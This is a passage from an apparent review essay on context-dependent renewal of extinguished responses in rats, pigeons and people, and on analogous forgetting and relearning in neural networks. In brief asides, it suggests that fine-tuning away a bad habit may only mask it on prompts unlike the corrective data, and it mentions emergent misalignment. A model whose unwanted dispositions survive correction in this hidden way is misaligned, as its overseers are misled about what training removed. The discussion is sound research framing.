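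Rapid reacquisition is the quick return of an extinguished response when the cue and the outcome occur together again. The first few pairings may remind the animal of the original training, in which one pairing usually followed another. In line with this idea, Bouton's laboratory found that the response returned more slowly if extinction had included occasional pairings.

All these effects are hard to explain if extinction completely erases what the animal learned. At least some of the original learning must survive, but it isn't clear how much. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues note that renewed responding is weaker than responding in animals that never had extinction. This could be because extinction erases part of the original learning, or because it erases nothing and the animal carries some of what it learned in extinction into other contexts. Theories also disagree about why extinction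 depends so much on its setting, and these effects don't settle that question.

### Renewal in people

*Renewal in human fear conditioning*, a review of 80 studies with a meta-analysis of 23, found that the ABA design produces the strongest renewal in people too. But the rise in people's responses after a change of context isn't always specific to what they learned.

Landkroon and colleagues, in *Renewal of conditioned fear responses using a film clip as the aversive unconditioned stimulus*, measured how strongly people expected an unpleasant film clip, how much they startled and how much they sweated. All three measures rose when people returned to the original context, but only expectation rose more for the cue that had signaled the clip than for a cue that had always been safe. The rise in startle and sweating for both cues could have been a general reaction to the sudden change in surroundings.

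Similarly, Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, had students judge from fictitious files whether a food eaten at a particular restaurant would cause diarrhea or vomiting. After extinction, a change of restaurant raised their expectation of both the illness that had followed the food and the other illness, which never had. Some of the apparent renewal was therefore a general increase in the expectation of illness.

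Not every study finds renewal in people. *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals* reports none when the virtual-reality room changed. One suggested reason is that extinction came so soon after the original learning that people applied it to both rooms. In earlier human studies, researchers typically waited a day between extinction and the test.

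*Renewal of instrumental avoidance in humans* (Urcelay, Symmons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on actions people take to protect themselves. In each, thirty students saw four abstract images, two of which signaled a loud noise. They could prevent the noise by pressing the space bar within the second before it was due. The context was the color of the screen, green or pink. The students learned to respond to one warning image on green and to the other on pink, then had extinction with the colors swapped. Each color was the training context for one image and the extinction context for the other, so neither was more threatening overall.

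In both experiments, the students pressed more for a warning image when it appeared on its original color. The color did not significantly affect their responses to the safe images, so the effect was more specific than in the studies of startle and illness. In the second experiment, however, pressing had barely declined during extinction, so the original color did not bring back a lost response. Urcelay and coauthors suggest that stress may have slowed extinction, since the students took part in February 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic approached.

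Clinicians care about renewal because exposure therapy works much like extinction. A patient with a phobia repeatedly faces the feared object without harm, often in a therapist's office. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* links the fragility of what patients learn in therapy to renewal, and *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* reports that exposure therapy is less effective after the context changes. A relapse at home is weak evidence of renewal by itself, because it could also be spontaneous recovery due to the passage of time, or reinstatement if the patient has had another fright.

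With drugs and alcohol, one lapse may lead to many. Rats in a renewal test soon stop pressing because they get no reward, but as Bouton, Todd and colleagues point out, a drinker who lapses gets the drink. That reward can lead to rapid reacquisition, in which the extinguished behavior is quickly relearned.

### Attempts to prevent renewal

Carrying out extinction in several contexts should reduce the return of the response. By the earlier calculations, using eight contexts instead of one should remove most of the remaining response in a new context, but only about a quarter in the original context.

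Chao (2024), in the thesis *Learning in Multiple Contexts*, combined sixteen experiments with 402 rats. On average, extinction in several contexts reduced renewal by 1.19 standard deviations compared with extinction in one (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.84). This very large effect is probably an overestimate. Results ranged from −0.78 to 7.86, and there were signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. For three experiments reported only as non-significant, Chao assumed a p-value of 0.06, which treats them as having narrowly missed significance.

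Nine of the sixteen experiments tested rats in the original context and seven in a new one, and some of each kind found no benefit from extinction in several contexts. In 2006, Bouton's laboratory found no significant benefit in either context. Thomas and colleagues found no benefit in the original context after 36 extinction trials, but did find one after 144. In experiments with a single extinction context, extra trials had not weakened ABA renewal (the return of the response in the original context), so several contexts and many trials may work only in combination. In people, *Renewal in human fear conditioning* presents evidence that renewal is reduced by extinction in several contexts and by making the training and extinction contexts more alike.

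Massive extinction in a single context has worked less well. It has not reduced the return of fear in the original context. In a new context, it prevented fear from returning in Tamai and Nakajima's rats, but it did not prevent lever pressing from returning.

Presenting a distinctive cue during extinction and again at the test can also reduce renewal, by serving as a reminder that the outcome no longer follows. In a 1994 experiment with rats, Brooks and Bouton turned on a light several times during extinction before a tone that had once signaled food. When the light also appeared in the original context, the rats responded less to the tone there. Dibbets and colleagues later used an ampersand on a screen as the cue and reduced the renewal of people's fear in the original context.

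Reminders have also worked in new contexts. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* (Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit, 2016) used pictures of drinks as reminders in an ABC design, and Gámez and colleagues report that this weakened renewal. Gámez and colleagues' own experiment used an AAB design and a neon picture of someone drinking juice. One group saw the picture on every extinction trial, another on 75% of them, and a third only at the test. In the test, all three groups judged one food with the picture and another without it, both in a different restaurant.

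Of the three groups, only the one that had seen the picture on every extinction trial rated the food shown with it lower than the other food. Gámez and colleagues conclude that a reminder has to be strongly associated with extinction to work. But this group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the picture only at the test (p = 0.077) or from the 75% group (p = 0.303). Bustamante and colleagues' reminder came before only 80% of extinction trials, and it is hard to see why 80% should be enough when 75% is not. With 16 to 19 people in each group, chance could easily account for the difference between the groups.

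In *Extinction Cues Do Not Reduce Recovery*, however, Quezada and colleagues found that a reminder of extinction did not reduce people's fear in a new context. Studies of people afraid of spiders or public speaking have found small effects or none. Gámez and colleagues think that the reminders in these studies were too weakly tied to the treatment. In one study, the reminders of the exposure session were a white laboratory coat, a clipboard and an unusual pen, but two of the three had also appeared in other parts of the study.

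The remaining method is to let the animal spend time in the original context without the outcome, so that the place stops signaling food or danger. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that if these visits removed context A's own share of control, the response there would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Bouton, Todd and colleagues tested this by giving sixteen rats four extra half-hour visits to context A, without the lever, for every extinction session in context B. All sixteen still pressed more in A than in B at the test, and the visits had no detectable effect on the size of that difference. In a fear experiment by Tamai and Nakajima, rats visited the original context on every day of extinction, with neither tone nor shock, and were still afraid of the tone when they heard it there.

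The rats in the AAB experiments spent only a quarter as many sessions in context A during extinction, but the lever was present, and their pressing in A fell sharply. They needed practice at pressing the lever in A without reward. Even then, most of them pressed more when they had a lever in a different context.

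## Why extinction depends on its setting more than the first learning does

A rat that learns to fear a tone in one chamber usually fears it about as much in another. If it then learns in the second chamber that the tone is harmless, its fear often returns when it hears the tone outside that chamber.

*Experimental Renewal in Human Participants* (Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues) describes a 1983 experiment in which Bouton and King found that rats' learned fear carried over to a second context, but its extinction there did not carry back to the first. Three groups of rats learned in context A that a tone signaled a shock. One group then had extinction in A, another had it in an equally familiar context B, and the third had none. The rats in B showed as much fear throughout extinction as the rats in A. All three groups then heard the tone in A. The rats with extinction in A showed very little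 fear, but those with extinction in B were as afraid on the first trial as the rats that had never had extinction.

The difference between extinction and first learning is a matter of degree, because first learning doesn't always carry over completely to a new setting. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned in context A to expect sugar or alcohol after a cue, and their responding did not drop immediately when they moved to context B. During extinction they responded less in B than in A, perhaps because A had become a signal for the reward. The rats had also spent time in every context before training, which reduces the loss from a move. Earlier experiments on instrumental responses had found the same difference between contexts. In a video game that Nelson and colleagues used with people, players learned in one fictitious galaxy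 that a colored sensor signaled an attack, and some of this learning did not carry over to another galaxy.

### Coming second, or being inhibitory

Extinction comes after the first learning, and it is inhibitory, meaning that the animal learns to expect nothing where it used to expect something. Bouton suggested that either difference could make extinction depend on context.

Inhibitory learning seems to transfer well to new contexts when it is the first thing an animal learns about a cue. Bouton and Nelson gave rats food after a light, but not when a tone accompanied the light. The tone suppressed the rats' response to the light just as well in a different context as in the original one.

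In 2002, Nelson tested whether learning becomes tied to its context because it is inhibitory or because it comes second. Some rats were trained in the reverse of the usual order, learning first that a tone signaled the absence of food and then that it signaled food. These rats responded less to the tone in a different context, while rats that had only had the tone paired with food responded just as much there. In a second experiment, the rats learned about food first and its absence second, and the inhibition weakened in a different context. Nelson and colleagues take this to mean that the second thing an animal learns about a cue becomes specific to its context, whether or not it is inhibitory.

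But in these experiments the tone had two meanings for one group and only one for the other, so the conflict between meanings might matter more than their order. Later experiments gave both groups the same total amount of each kind of training. One group learned that the tone signaled food, then no food, then food again. The other group had the first two phases in the opposite order. Both groups responded less in a new context, even though the first group was only relearning what it had learned first. A matching experiment that ended with inhibition gave the same result. Once a cue has had contradictory meanings, the most recent learning about it seems to depend on context, even if it repeats the first.

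Nelson and Callejas-Aguilera found in 2007 that a second lesson depends on its context only if it contradicts the first. People learned that a garden product made flowers grow. Some then learned that it produced both flowers and bugs, and others that it now produced only bugs. In a different context, only the second group lost what it had learned about the bugs.

The effect of punishment also depends on its setting. A punished rat still gets food for pressing a lever, but it also gets a shock. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that lever pressing still returns in the original context if the punishment took place in a different one.

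Latent inhibition is a well-known exception to the pattern that first learning depends less on context than later learning does. Animals that have often heard a tone with no consequence are slow to learn later that it signals food. Gershman, Blei and Niv note in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* that this delay shrinks if the two phases take place in different contexts. The animals' first lesson, that the tone means nothing, therefore depends on context even though it contradicted nothing they had learned before.

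Fine-tuning a model on good answers to remove a bad habit also teaches a second lesson that contradicts the first. If networks behaved like these animals, the habit would spread widely, but the correction would work mainly on prompts resembling the corrective data.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner calculation described earlier, which treats the context as another cue and adds the two strengths together.

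Bouton proposed that the context gates the effect of extinction. In his account, first learning connects the cue directly with the outcome. Extinction leaves that connection in place and adds an inhibitory one, which works only when the cue occurs in the extinction context. In any other context, the cue activates only the original connection.

Rosas, García-Gutiérrez and Callejas-Aguilera suggested in 2006 that surprise makes animals and people attend to context. The learner can ignore context while a cue has one reliable meaning. Once that meaning becomes ambiguous, the learner starts to notice the context, and whatever it learns from then on becomes specific to that context.

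Gershman and colleagues propose that animals explain events by inferring hidden causes. For a rat in a chamber, one hidden cause might amount to "the shocker is on" and another to "the shocker is off." If events change enough, the rat infers that a new cause is at work and learns about it separately, leaving what it knows about the old cause intact. (Persona explanations of emergent misalignment have a similar form, with a character in place of the cause.)

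| Explanation | ABA | ABC | AAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths add | Strong renewal | Weaker renewal | None, if the test context is neutral |
| Context gates extinction | Renewal | Renewal | Renewal |
| Surprise draws attention to context | Renewal | Renewal | Renewal |
| New hidden cause | Strong renewal | Weaker renewal | Renewal only if the change in outcome is enough to suggest a new cause |

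### Evidence against simple addition

Bouton and Ricker's rats showed AAB renewal, which is the clearest problem for addition. Addition could still explain it if the extinction context had become a safety signal. Some of the correction would then have gone to the context instead of the cue, and the cue's remaining strength would reappear elsewhere. Bouton and King checked for this in rats that had learned to fear both a tone and a light. All three groups had extinction with the light in context B. If B had already become a safety signal for the rats whose fear of the tone had been extinguished there, they should have lost their fear of the light sooner than the others. The groups did not differ measurably.

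In the same experiment, moving the rats from context A to B did not reduce their fear. This counts against the idea that the tone and context A had formed a configural cue with its own strength, because the move would have removed that cue and reduced the fear. The argument is weaker where a change of context does reduce responding, as it did in the rats that expected sugar or alcohol.

Nelson and colleagues found ABC renewal in their video game even though the test galaxy was neutral, and saw no sign that the extinction galaxy had become a safety signal. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* (Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux, 2021) reports ABA, ABC and AAB renewal of responses that rats make to avoid an unpleasant outcome. Its design limited the influence of any direct link between context and outcome.

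Urcelay and colleagues' experiments with students are similar, because the two screen colors had matching histories. In the second experiment, the students also rated how strongly they expected the noise, and their ratings closely followed their key presses. Urcelay and colleagues conclude that the color probably worked like an occasion setter, controlling whether the students applied what they had learned in extinction.

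These results show that renewal can occur without addition, but they don't rule out a contribution from addition. A gate alone would make all three kinds of renewal equally strong, yet ABA renewal is usually the strongest. Some of the original learning is probably tied to context A and adds to the response when the animal returns there.

### What makes a stimulus a context

The gate and attention accounts make the same predictions for all three designs but differ in what else should depend on context. On the attention account, surprise makes an animal attend to its surroundings, so anything else it learns afterwards should also become specific to them. The rats that relearned their first lesson in a third phase fit this prediction, because their relearning depended on context. Latent inhibition doesn't fit, because it depends on context even though a tone without consequences gives an animal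 little reason to attend to the room.

In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues tested what pigeons treat as context. Seven pigeons moved freely around a plus-shaped arena 3.5 meters across and chose between pairs of images on small touchscreens. They first learned which image brought food while working at one location with a white screen. Extinction took place in a different arm of the arena, which had its own lighting and landmark, and on a colored screen. For the test, the experimenters restored either the original location or the white screen, but not both.

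The small screen brought back more responses than the whole change of location when its color stayed visible while the birds chose. It did not do so in a second experiment, where the color appeared only before the images and was gone about a second before the choice. Peschken and colleagues conclude that any stimulus can become a context if the animal learns to use it as one. This makes it easier to compare an animal's surroundings with a language model's prompt, in which the context and the question are both text.

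*CONTEXT LEARNING IN EXTINCTION* (Peschken, 2026) reports recordings from single brain cells in pigeons during ABA and AAB renewal. The abstract describes the recordings as a direct test of the attention account and a generalization account, in which first learning spreads broadly but the animal's existing representation of the original context limits how far extinction can spread. It does not state which account the recordings favor.

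### When to infer a new cause

Of the four accounts, only the hidden-cause one calculates when a learner should revise an old belief and when it should form a new one. Suppose an animal has had t trials and attributes N of them to a certain cause. In Gershman and colleagues' model, before the animal sees what happens on the next trial, the probability that the same cause will produce it is N/(t + α), and the probability of a new cause is α/(t + α). A small α means that the animal expects few causes, and Gershman and colleagues set α to 0.1. Once the animal observes the trial, it uses Bayes' rule to adjust these probabilities according to how well each cause predicts what it observed.

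Suppose a rat has had 20 shocks after a tone in context A and attributes them all to one cause. It then hears the tone in context B without a shock. The initial odds are 20 to 0.1, or 200 to 1, in favor of the old cause. But the rat has only known that cause to produce shocks, and only in A. If the rat started with no preference between shock and no shock or among three possible contexts, it now gives the old cause a 1/22 chance of producing no shock and a 1/23 chance of operating in B. For a new cause, the chances are 1/2 and 1/3. The trial is therefore about 84 times as likely under a new cause, which reduces the odds in favor of the old cause to about 2.4 to 1.

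After one odd trial, the old cause is still slightly more likely than a new one. The table shows the effect of more such trials, and of changing only the context or only the outcome. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the tone, which is always present, and assumes that the new trials all come from either the old cause or a single new one.

| What changes after 20 shocks in context A | Probability of a new cause after 1 trial | After 3 trials | After 5 trials |
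|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 2% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Outcome only | 2% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Context and outcome | 30% | 72% | 95% |

A change of context alone doesn't lead the rat to infer a new cause, so what it learned first carries over. Its expectation of a shock is 0.95 in context A and 0.94 on its first trial in context B. If the shocks also stop, the rat soon infers a new cause, and further trials without shock no longer affect its beliefs about the old one.

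Gershman and colleagues simulated 50 extinction trials. After 50 trials in B, the calculation puts the expectation of shock at 0.04 in B, 0.91 in A and 0.47 in a new context C. The rat recognizes the old cause in A, but C resembles neither A nor B, so the rat gives both causes similar weight. The model can also explain latent inhibition, since the context and the outcome both change between the two phases.

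AAB renewal is harder for the model to explain. If extinction takes place in A, only the outcome changes, and the simulated rat attributes all 70 trials to one cause. Its expectation of shock ends at 0.29 in A and is 0.30 in a new context, so there is almost no renewal. Extinction is also less complete than in real rats. Gershman and colleagues point out that a new cause can produce renewal if the animal thinks it might bring the outcome, but in this example the rat gives a new cause only about a 3% chance.

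The account also offers an explanation for why some rats show no renewal. Rats don't show ABA renewal if conditioning and extinction both take place before they are about 22 days old, but they do if extinction comes later. Gershman and colleagues reproduce this result by setting α to zero for the young rats, which prevents them from inferring new causes. They explain the effects of damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, in the same way. The evidence on hippocampal damage is mixed, since one kind of damage before training impaired renewal, but two earlier studies using other methods found that renewal survived.

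### Gradual extinction

If a sudden change makes an animal infer a new cause, a gradual change might let it revise the old one instead. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this prediction in rats that had learned from three pairings to expect a shock after a tone. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 more times in the same chamber. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A third group got the same number of shocks, but on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No group got shocks on the last nine trials.

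In one experiment, the rats heard the tone again 30 days later. In another, they got two reminder shocks, without the tone, before hearing it again. The table shows the percentage of time the rats spent freezing, a sign of fear, while the tone played.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
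| Shocks became rarer | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Shocks became more frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The two groups that got shocks during extinction got the same number, so the number of shocks can't explain why fear returned in only one of them. The differences are much clearer after the reminder shocks than after 30 days.

In the 30-day experiment, the rats also heard the tone the day after extinction. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) corrected an error in the analysis in *Corrigendum* and found that freezing had risen by then in both groups that had received shocks during extinction, but not in the standard group. The main result still held, but fear in the gradual group was low only at the later test.

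The original hidden-cause model inspired these experiments but did not explain the difference between gradual extinction and its reverse. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) had to add several assumptions in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*. In their version, old causes become less likely with time, and recent trials count for more. Between sessions, the animal settles on the most likely history of causes and forgets that it was unsure. It also tends to repeat what it did on the last trial. Removing any one of these assumptions stopped the model from reproducing the overall pattern.

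With time, a new cause can appear even when the context stays the same. With Song and colleagues' settings, three pairings raise the old cause's predicted chance of a shock to 0.79. If we count time in hours and again leave out the tone, a day later the old cause has a weight of 0.37 and a new cause has a weight of 0.2. The chance of no shock is 0.21 under the old cause and 0.95 under a new one. If no shock follows the first tone, the new cause therefore becomes 71% likely, because 0.2 × 0.95 is larger than 0.37 × 0.21. If a shock does follow, the new cause is only 3% likely.

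Both groups that received shocks during extinction got one on the first trial, so the difference between them had to emerge later. In the model, the group whose shocks became rarer gradually lowers its estimate of how often the old cause produces a shock. The other group goes four trials without a shock and then gets shocks more and more often, which makes two causes a better explanation than one.

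Song and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match the experiments, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. The model also gets some results wrong. It predicts that freezing keeps falling the day after extinction, but it rose in both groups that had received shocks. Nor does the model predict the overall increase in fear in the group whose shocks became more frequent.

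Other tests of gradual extinction have had mixed results. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* extended the finding to people. But when Kehoe and White gradually weakened the unpleasant stimulus given to rabbits, the response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a steady reduction in intensity might not have felt steady to the rabbits.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, also reduced shock intensity but found a benefit. They conditioned rats with 0.8-milliamp shocks, then lowered the shocks to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before stopping them. Six experiments, with eight rats in most groups, compared this with standard extinction and other procedures.

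| Experiment | What it tested | Fear after a delay, compared with standard extinction | Fear after a reminder shock, compared with standard extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradual extinction | Less | – |
| 2 | Gradual extinction again | No clear difference | Less |
| 3 | Whether the order of intensities mattered | No clear difference | Less, but not with the intensities in mixed order |
| 4 | Whether weak shocks alone were enough | Less, but not after an immediate switch to the weakest shock | No clear difference |
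| 5 | A different context for conditioning | Less in the same context, more after a change | – |
| 6 | Three weeks between conditioning and extinction | Less without the wait, more with it | Less without the wait, more with it |

Small groups probably explain some of the null results. When Kennedy and colleagues combined all six experiments, the 46 rats given ordinary gradual extinction showed about 0.9 standard deviations less fear after a delay than the 47 given standard extinction.

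The last two experiments contradicted the version of the hidden-cause model that Kennedy and colleagues tested, in which only surprising outcomes can create a new cause. They fit the broader idea that a change of context or a long wait can also create one. The result with the change of context has a simpler explanation, because the gradual group had received 24 weak shocks in the test chamber, while the standard group had never been shocked there. That explanation doesn't apply to the experiment with the three-week wait, because all its rats had learned their fear in the test chamber.

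These experiments measured the return of fear after time or a reminder, not after a move to a different context. Popik and colleagues, whose work Kennedy and colleagues discuss, did test renewal and found less of it when a very weak shock (0.1 milliamps) followed the cue during extinction. Their rats had learned with a 0.5-milliamp shock, so the drop was smaller than the one that failed to help in Kennedy and colleagues' fourth experiment.

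## Conditioning experiments run on artificial neural networks

In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) produced renewal in an artificial neural network that steers a simulated robot through a virtual T-shaped maze. The network's only input is a strip of 30 colored pixels from the robot's camera. The maze is lit red in context A and white in context B, and no separate signal identifies the context.

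The network estimates how much reward each available move will eventually bring. The robot makes the move with the highest estimate 70% of the time and otherwise picks a move at random. After a move, training changes its estimate Q by

ΔQ = α(R + γQ′ − Q)

where R is the reward the move brought, Q′ is the highest estimate for the next move, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is a prediction error like the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that the target, R + γQ′, includes a prediction of what is still to come. Backpropagation uses the error to adjust the network's four hidden layers.

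During training in A, the robot earned 11 points at the end of the left arm and 1 at the end of the right arm, and lost a point for each step. After 300 trials, the light changed to white, which marked context B, and the left arm's extra 10 points stopped. The habit carried over to B, where the robot kept turning left for about 50 trials before gradually losing its preference. After 300 trials in B, it returned to A, still without the extra points, and abruptly began to favor the left arm again. It chose that arm 59% more often at the start of this test than at the end of extinction. Walther and colleagues report this as a renewal score of 0.59. In the rat experiment they were imitating, untreated rats scored 1.08, nearly twice the robot's score, and rats given a drug that altered learning in the hippocampus scored 0.45.

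In a more complicated maze, the robot learned to steer around a zone that carried a 20-point penalty. It stopped avoiding the zone in B, where entering it brought no extra penalty, and avoided it again when it returned to A. Walther and colleagues also ran an ABC test in the T-maze, using lights that mixed red and blue. Renewal was weaker under these lights than in A, and weaker still under the light with less red.

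Other models of renewal usually receive the context as a separate input. *ConFER* (2024), a model of fear learning with its own connections for contexts, produces a full return of fear in the ABA design and slightly less in ABC. An older model by Redish and colleagues also has a context signal. When Walther and colleagues ran it in the T-maze, it either changed its behavior on the first unrewarded trial in B or never stopped turning left. The network that worked from pixels kept turning left at first in B and gradually stopped, as rats do.

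### How replay separates the contexts

The network trains on old experiences as well as new ones. Each step stores the image, the move, the reward and the next image as one experience in a replay memory. Training then draws random batches from this memory. Once the memory is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one.

The standard memory held 5,000 experiences. If a trial takes five steps, that is 1,000 trials, more than the whole experiment. Walther and colleagues also tried a memory of 150 experiences, or about 30 trials. With this smaller memory, the robot learned to turn left just as well, but it stopped sooner in B and did not start again in A (renewal score −0.14). In the maze with the costly zone, renewal grew steadily with the size of the memory and became reliable above about 4,000 experiences.

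Walther and colleagues measured how differently each layer of the network responded to images from contexts A and B. After training in A alone, the difference was clear in the pixels but shrank from layer to layer, until little was left near the output. The light in A had always been red, so its color had never helped to predict a reward. Similarly, when the tone was always on for Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, it did not help them predict a reward.

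Extinction in B changed this only if the memory was large. The batches then included left turns that had earned 11 points in red light and others that had earned 1 point in white light. With equal numbers of each, a network that ignored the color could at best predict 6 points every time and be wrong by 5, an error it could avoid by using the color. By the end of extinction, the two contexts were more distinct in the upper layers than in the pixels.

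The small memory no longer held any experiences from red light after about 30 trials in B. The remaining experiences did not conflict with each other, so the upper layers never separated the contexts. As a result, the new learning overwrote the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Replay therefore turns extinction in B into contrast training, in which A remains an S+ and B becomes an S−. The robot turns left again in A because replay kept training the network on the rewarded left turns made there. In animals, by contrast, psychologists usually take renewal to mean that a response survived after its training stopped.

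Walther and colleagues argue that animals may be more like the robot than this suggests, because the hippocampus also replays past experiences. If so, damage to the hippocampus before extinction should weaken renewal, and later damage should have no effect. The evidence is mixed. Some treatments given before extinction left renewal intact, and several studies found that damage after extinction reduced it. Walther and colleagues suggest that damage after extinction may have interrupted replay that was still going on.

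The Rescorla–Wagner calculation in earlier sections gave strong ABA renewal without replay, at 0.75 of the trained response, but it treated the context as being as salient as the features common to both settings. In the maze, the walls and layout were the same in both contexts, and after training in A hardly any information about color reached the upper layers. If the shared features are 20 times as salient as the color, the same calculation gives a response of 0.09 on the return to A. A response can come back only if something about the original context controlled it, and training in a single context does little to establish that control.

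### Changes in individual units

*Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (Kappel and Cheng, 2025) reports a similar experiment with a larger network, whose units were examined one by one. The robot could occupy 238 positions in a T-maze, with white light in context A and blue light in context B. It learned to go to the left arm in A, stopped in B, and went left again when returned to A. When the light stayed white throughout, it did not resume going left.

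Many units in the upper layers responded only when the robot was in a particular part of the maze. They resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a certain spot. Only about 6% of these units were tuned to a place in both contexts. The rest were silent in the other context or responded to something else, such as the robot's heading. When the robot went back to context A, much of the old pattern of activity returned along with the old behavior.

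Kappel and Cheng found that about a third of the units in the first layer responded to context alone, but only four units in the second layer did across twenty runs of the experiment, and none did in the top two layers. There were still none in the top two layers when they added 160 inputs that signaled only the context. Information about context was mixed with information about place, so a researcher looking for a single "context unit" near the output to switch off would not have found one.

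Kappel and Cheng also varied how blue the light in B was. Even a faint tint was enough for renewal, although the network's overall activity in A and B was then very similar. At a tenth of the full color difference, most place-tuned units hardly changed, but a few changed a great deal.

When replay was then limited to the last five trials, the habit did not return at any level of tint, although the units still responded somewhat differently in the two contexts with the bluest light. A network can therefore have noticeably different activity in two contexts without renewal, or show renewal when most of its activity is similar in both, so comparing overall activity is a poor way to check whether a disposition is gated by context.

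Neither study reports an AAB test, the design that best distinguishes the theories of renewal in animals. Replay would probably not produce renewal in an AAB test, because the rewarded and unrewarded experiences would occur under the same light, so the network could not use color to tell them apart.

### What overwriting leaves behind

A robot that no longer turns left in A may still retain something from its training there. One test is whether it relearns the turn faster than a robot without that training learns it, but the maze studies did not run this test.

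Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured relearning in speech recognition models. They trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. In their main example, they trained models on German and then only on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the models' accuracy at predicting German text had fallen to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% they scored when scrambled input replaced the audio.

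When the German training resumed, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Most of the advantage therefore came from the earlier German, not just from having learned another language first. The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the audio. Swapping those layers for the same layers of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than swapping any others.

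Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, found a similar saving for individual facts in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned a set of invented facts and then trained on a stream of about 3,000 others. Partway through that stream, Zhou retrained it on the first set, and relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a new one. Earlier training on a wrong answer to the same question gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question does not explain the saving. The model had only partly forgotten the first set and still slightly favored the right answers before retraining, but the saving remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

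Faster relearning is more like rapid reacquisition in animals than like renewal. It appears only when training on the old material resumes, so a test that changes only the prompt or setting would not reveal it.

A network can also recover forgotten material while training only on new material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on invented biographies. They then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only some of the old ones. Recall of the old facts without overlapping answers collapsed, partly recovered as the same fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

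Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simpler network, where the input for each fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

Here μ is a feature common to all facts, e_i is a feature distinctive to one fact, and α sets the share, or salience, of the common feature. Training on new facts moves the network's internal representation of every old fact by an amount proportional to α times the average error on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors mostly push in the same direction, and all the representations shift toward that part together. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, but the network now answers from the wrong part of the vocabulary.

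The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the representation that is specific to each fact, including the new ones. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with answering them correctly, so further training reduces it, and many of the old facts become accessible again. Without normalization, the collapse in the simpler network was permanent. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the old facts faded gradually, with no collapse or recovery.

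If a network suddenly stops giving a response during narrow retraining, that is therefore weak evidence that it has erased the response. Training on corrective answers that all resemble each other, such as refusals, might hide an unwanted behavior in the same way, though Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than behaviors.

Most remedies for overwriting add something to ordinary training, such as replay, protection for important weights or separate parts of the network for separate tasks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether overwriting results partly from poorly organized representations. If so, a network with better organized representations would need less replay than the maze robots did.

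### Practicing one task at a time

In 2018, Timo Flesch and colleagues compared how people and neural networks learned two ways of categorizing the same images. According to *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, people benefit from learning such tasks in separate blocks. Standard networks, however, need the tasks mixed, because otherwise learning the second overwrites the first.

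*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that people tend to do better with separate blocks when a simple rule governs the task, and with mixed practice when there is no such rule. It links the benefit of mixing in networks to learning that changes the weights, because in that kind of learning new material overwrites old.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reproduces the human advantage from blocked training with two changes to the network. First, the signal that identifies the current task carries over partly from previous trials. This makes the tasks harder to tell apart when they alternate but matters little when each has its own block. Second, a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, trains the network to use different hidden units for different tasks. Training on one task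 then interferes less with the other, even without replay.

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) studied how people and networks keep two tasks apart. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes the experiment, in which people saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness and decided whether to plant each one. Whether a tree would grow depended only on its leafiness in one garden and only on its branchiness in the other.

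A network can solve this task in two ways, depending on how strong its initial connections are. In lazy learning, as Flesch and colleagues call it, the hidden layer represents both leafiness and branchiness in both gardens, and learning mostly changes how the output uses them. In rich learning, the hidden layer compresses the feature that is irrelevant in the current garden and represents the two tasks along orthogonal (perpendicular) directions, so a change in one need not affect the other. Rich learning is slower but more robust. Flesch and colleagues found orthogonal representations in brains as well as in networks.

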